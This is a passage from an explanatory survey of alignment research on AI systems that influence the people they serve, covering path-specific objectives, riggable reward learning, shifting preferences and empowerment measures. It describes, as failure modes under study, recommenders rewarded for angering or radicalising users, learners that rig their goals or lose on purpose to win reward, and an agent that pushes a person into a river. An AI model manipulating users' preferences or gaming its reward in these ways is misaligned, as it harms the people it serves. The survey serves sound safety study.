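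The list of actions also has to cover every way a forecast affects people. Hudson imagines a professor who asks which restaurant he would enjoy but not which dish, so the forecast can still influence what he orders. Asking about ever finer details solves this, and Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the options keeps the number of questions small. Other effects are harder to list. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bank that forecasts loan defaults. The bank could make a separate forecast for each interest rate, but customers may also change how they pay their bills because they know a model is used to assess them.

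### Leaving the person out of the score

Recommenders and assistants act on people directly, so hiding their outputs would make them useless. Farquhar and colleagues instead change how the score counts an action's effects. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it deliberately, as with someone's political beliefs. Their *path-specific objective* gives an action credit for all its effects except those that come from changing the delicate part:

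score(a) = U(a, Z₀)

Here U is the ordinary score, a is the action, and Z₀ is the state the person would have been in after some default action.

Suppose a user clicks on six of the next ten posts after seeing an angry post, and on four after seeing a calm one. If the calm post is the default, the path-specific score counts four later clicks whichever post she sees.

| Post | Chance of a click on the post itself | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
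|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Angry, dull | 30% | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Angry, gripping | 70% | 6.7 | 4.7 |

The ordinary score ranks both angry posts, the dull one and the gripping one, above the calm post. The path-specific score doesn't rank the dull angry post above the calm one, because its only advantage was that it made her angry. But it still ranks the gripping post above the calm one, even though the gripping post makes her just as angry as the dull one does.

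Her anger is then a side effect, which the path-specific score neither rewards nor penalises. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that best suits a user's current views also radicalises her. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions chosen for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though, and users' views on their simulated news site were not stable, because even random recommendations changed them.

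The system can also take advantage of changes it had no reason to cause. In another simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often consider this desirable, because the agent adapts to its surroundings. It is less attractive in a recommender, which wouldn't try to make users angry but would show angry users whatever angry people click on.

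To calculate the score, designers must estimate Z₀. They can simulate a trusted default policy, write down a rule for how people usually change, or assume that the person stays as she is. On the simulated news site, all three added less than 15% to training time and barely affected accuracy. The score is harder to estimate for real users. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine it from experiments alone, because it combines what happens after the angry post with opinions the person would have had only after the calm one, and nobody can observe both together.

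Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. If a tutor's designers classed all of a pupil's beliefs as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching her anything.

### Learning what someone wants without deciding it

An assistant that learns a person's goals while acting on them can also gain from influencing her by making her goals easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

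| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent may say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is *riggable* if the learner can change which goal it should expect to end up with. Here, the child asks the mother and collects 10 points, so asking teaches the child nothing. Armstrong and colleagues show that such a learner may even choose actions that are certain to be worse by the standard of every goal it is considering, if they push the result towards an easier goal.

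Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the goal and the learner's actions only help to discover it. This is a stronger condition than being unriggable. In one example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to getting the point if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

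Armstrong and colleagues present a method that makes any such learning process uninfluenceable. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the goal depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For instance, an assistant could use what the commuter would have said about buses and trains if it had never spoken to her.

That works well if she already has a preference. If she is still finding out whether she likes the bus, she may not yet have a preference for the assistant to discover, and her conversations with it may help form one. The designers can still choose a fact to stand in for her preference, such as her answer on the day she installed the app, but she may later have good reasons to think differently.

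### Whose judgement counts when preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences a system should satisfy if they change over time and the system can change them. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states s, actions a and a single reward function. Their version adds the person's *cognitive state* θ, which includes anything that affects her judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. It has two main parts:

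- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), how a person in cognitive state θ would judge that step

The model records how every version of a person would judge every step, but leaves open whose judgement counts.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can make Bob believe in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob currently rates each such step at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If the system counts Bob's rating at the time, converting him scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one, so the total is positive from the third step. They prove more generally that when a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the best long-run average reward is higher after it than before.

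They compare eight definitions of what the system should optimise.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Often rewards changing her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can keep her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | Hers as she would have become without the system | Can't help her improve on that, and may still reward influence |
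| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Still allows tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often leaves nothing to do |

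A system that counts only a person's initial judgement can still be rewarded for changing her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become one and keeps him writing poetry after he has come to hate it. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing in them, and would persuade him again if he began to doubt them.

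ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The system may act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that everyone agrees on, such as lessons that both the beginner and the graduate value. However, it also lets every possible version of the person veto a plan, including a version that only manipulation could produce. Bob as a believer in conspiracy theories would object to any plan that showed him fewer of them than doing nothing would, and Bob as he is now would object to any plan that showed him more, so the system can only do nothing.

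Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are small and hand-made, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The failures can't easily be blamed on missing data, because the systems in these examples know exactly what every version of the person wants. The same numbers can also fit a different story about Bob in which the influence seems welcome, so the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which version of him to trust. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of this kind.

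### Rewarding options

An assistant could instead be rewarded for what a person is *able* to do, so it wouldn't have to predict or judge her choices. One measure is *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that her actions could carry about what happens next. If the commuter can reliably take either the bus or the train, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the app sells only train tickets, her empowerment is zero. If she took the train every day, the entropy of her choices would be zero, but she would still have 1 bit of empowerment as long as the bus remained available.

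Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that systems designed to do what people intend will tend to make people more predictable, because simple goals are easier to satisfy. They propose adding a separate term to the objective to protect *agency*, meaning a person's future ability to pursue goals that are good for her. Each goal has a value that reflects both its benefit and her ability to achieve it. The term is the sum of these values after an action, with a penalty weight applied to the value of any goal that has become worse.

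As written, the formula can score destroying a goal higher than damaging it, because it multiplies the penalty weight by the value the goal has left. Suppose she has two goals worth 10 each and the penalty weight is −2. An action that raises one goal to 25 and cuts the other to 5 scores 25 − 2 × 5 = 15, which is less than the 20 for leaving her alone. But if the action makes the second goal impossible, its value is zero and the score is 25 − 2 × 0 = 25. Basing the penalty on the amount lost would avoid this.

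Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. When the values she placed on them drifted at random, she kept choosing all four. They then added an assistant that recommended the option it estimated she valued most, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value to her. This nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ended up choosing a single option. Such small nudges can have this effect because random changes mostly cancel out, while nudges in one direction add up. Over 10,000 steps, random changes of size 1 typically add up to about 100, and a steady nudge of 0.005 adds up to 50.

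An assistant that relied on the simulated person's original values still narrowed her choices, but by less. A hard limit on how far the assistant could push any value preserved her options, which Mitelut and colleagues call a trivial result. The simulation is better evidence of accidental influence than of their claim about predictability, because the assistant recommended what it estimated she liked, and its recommendations were not selected for making her simpler.

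Protecting one person's options can reduce someone else's. An assistant could keep the commuter's plans open by holding a refundable seat on every evening train, and other passengers would find the trains full. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this in simulated worlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander. In 106 layouts, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. An assistant that maximised the sum of both raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less. Maximising the sum therefore only partly solves the problem, and a company might hesitate to sell an assistant that serves its customer less well.

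An assistant could probably game a measure of options too. If the app lists red and blue buses separately, a simple count of her options rises even though she has no new way to travel. Empowerment would also rise if it were calculated from the colour of the bus. Weighting options by how much she values them would remove the gain from such padding, but it would again reward the assistant for influencing her, because it could raise its score by persuading her to value whatever is already available. These predictions come from the formulas, not from experiments. Researchers could test them by asking people to list the options that matter to them before they use an assistant, and checking later whether those options are still open.

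An assistant rewarded only for keeping a person's options open could discourage things the person wants, even if it measured those options accurately. Buying a house, having a child or training as a surgeon closes off many other possibilities, often for years, so the assistant would have a reason to advise against all of them.
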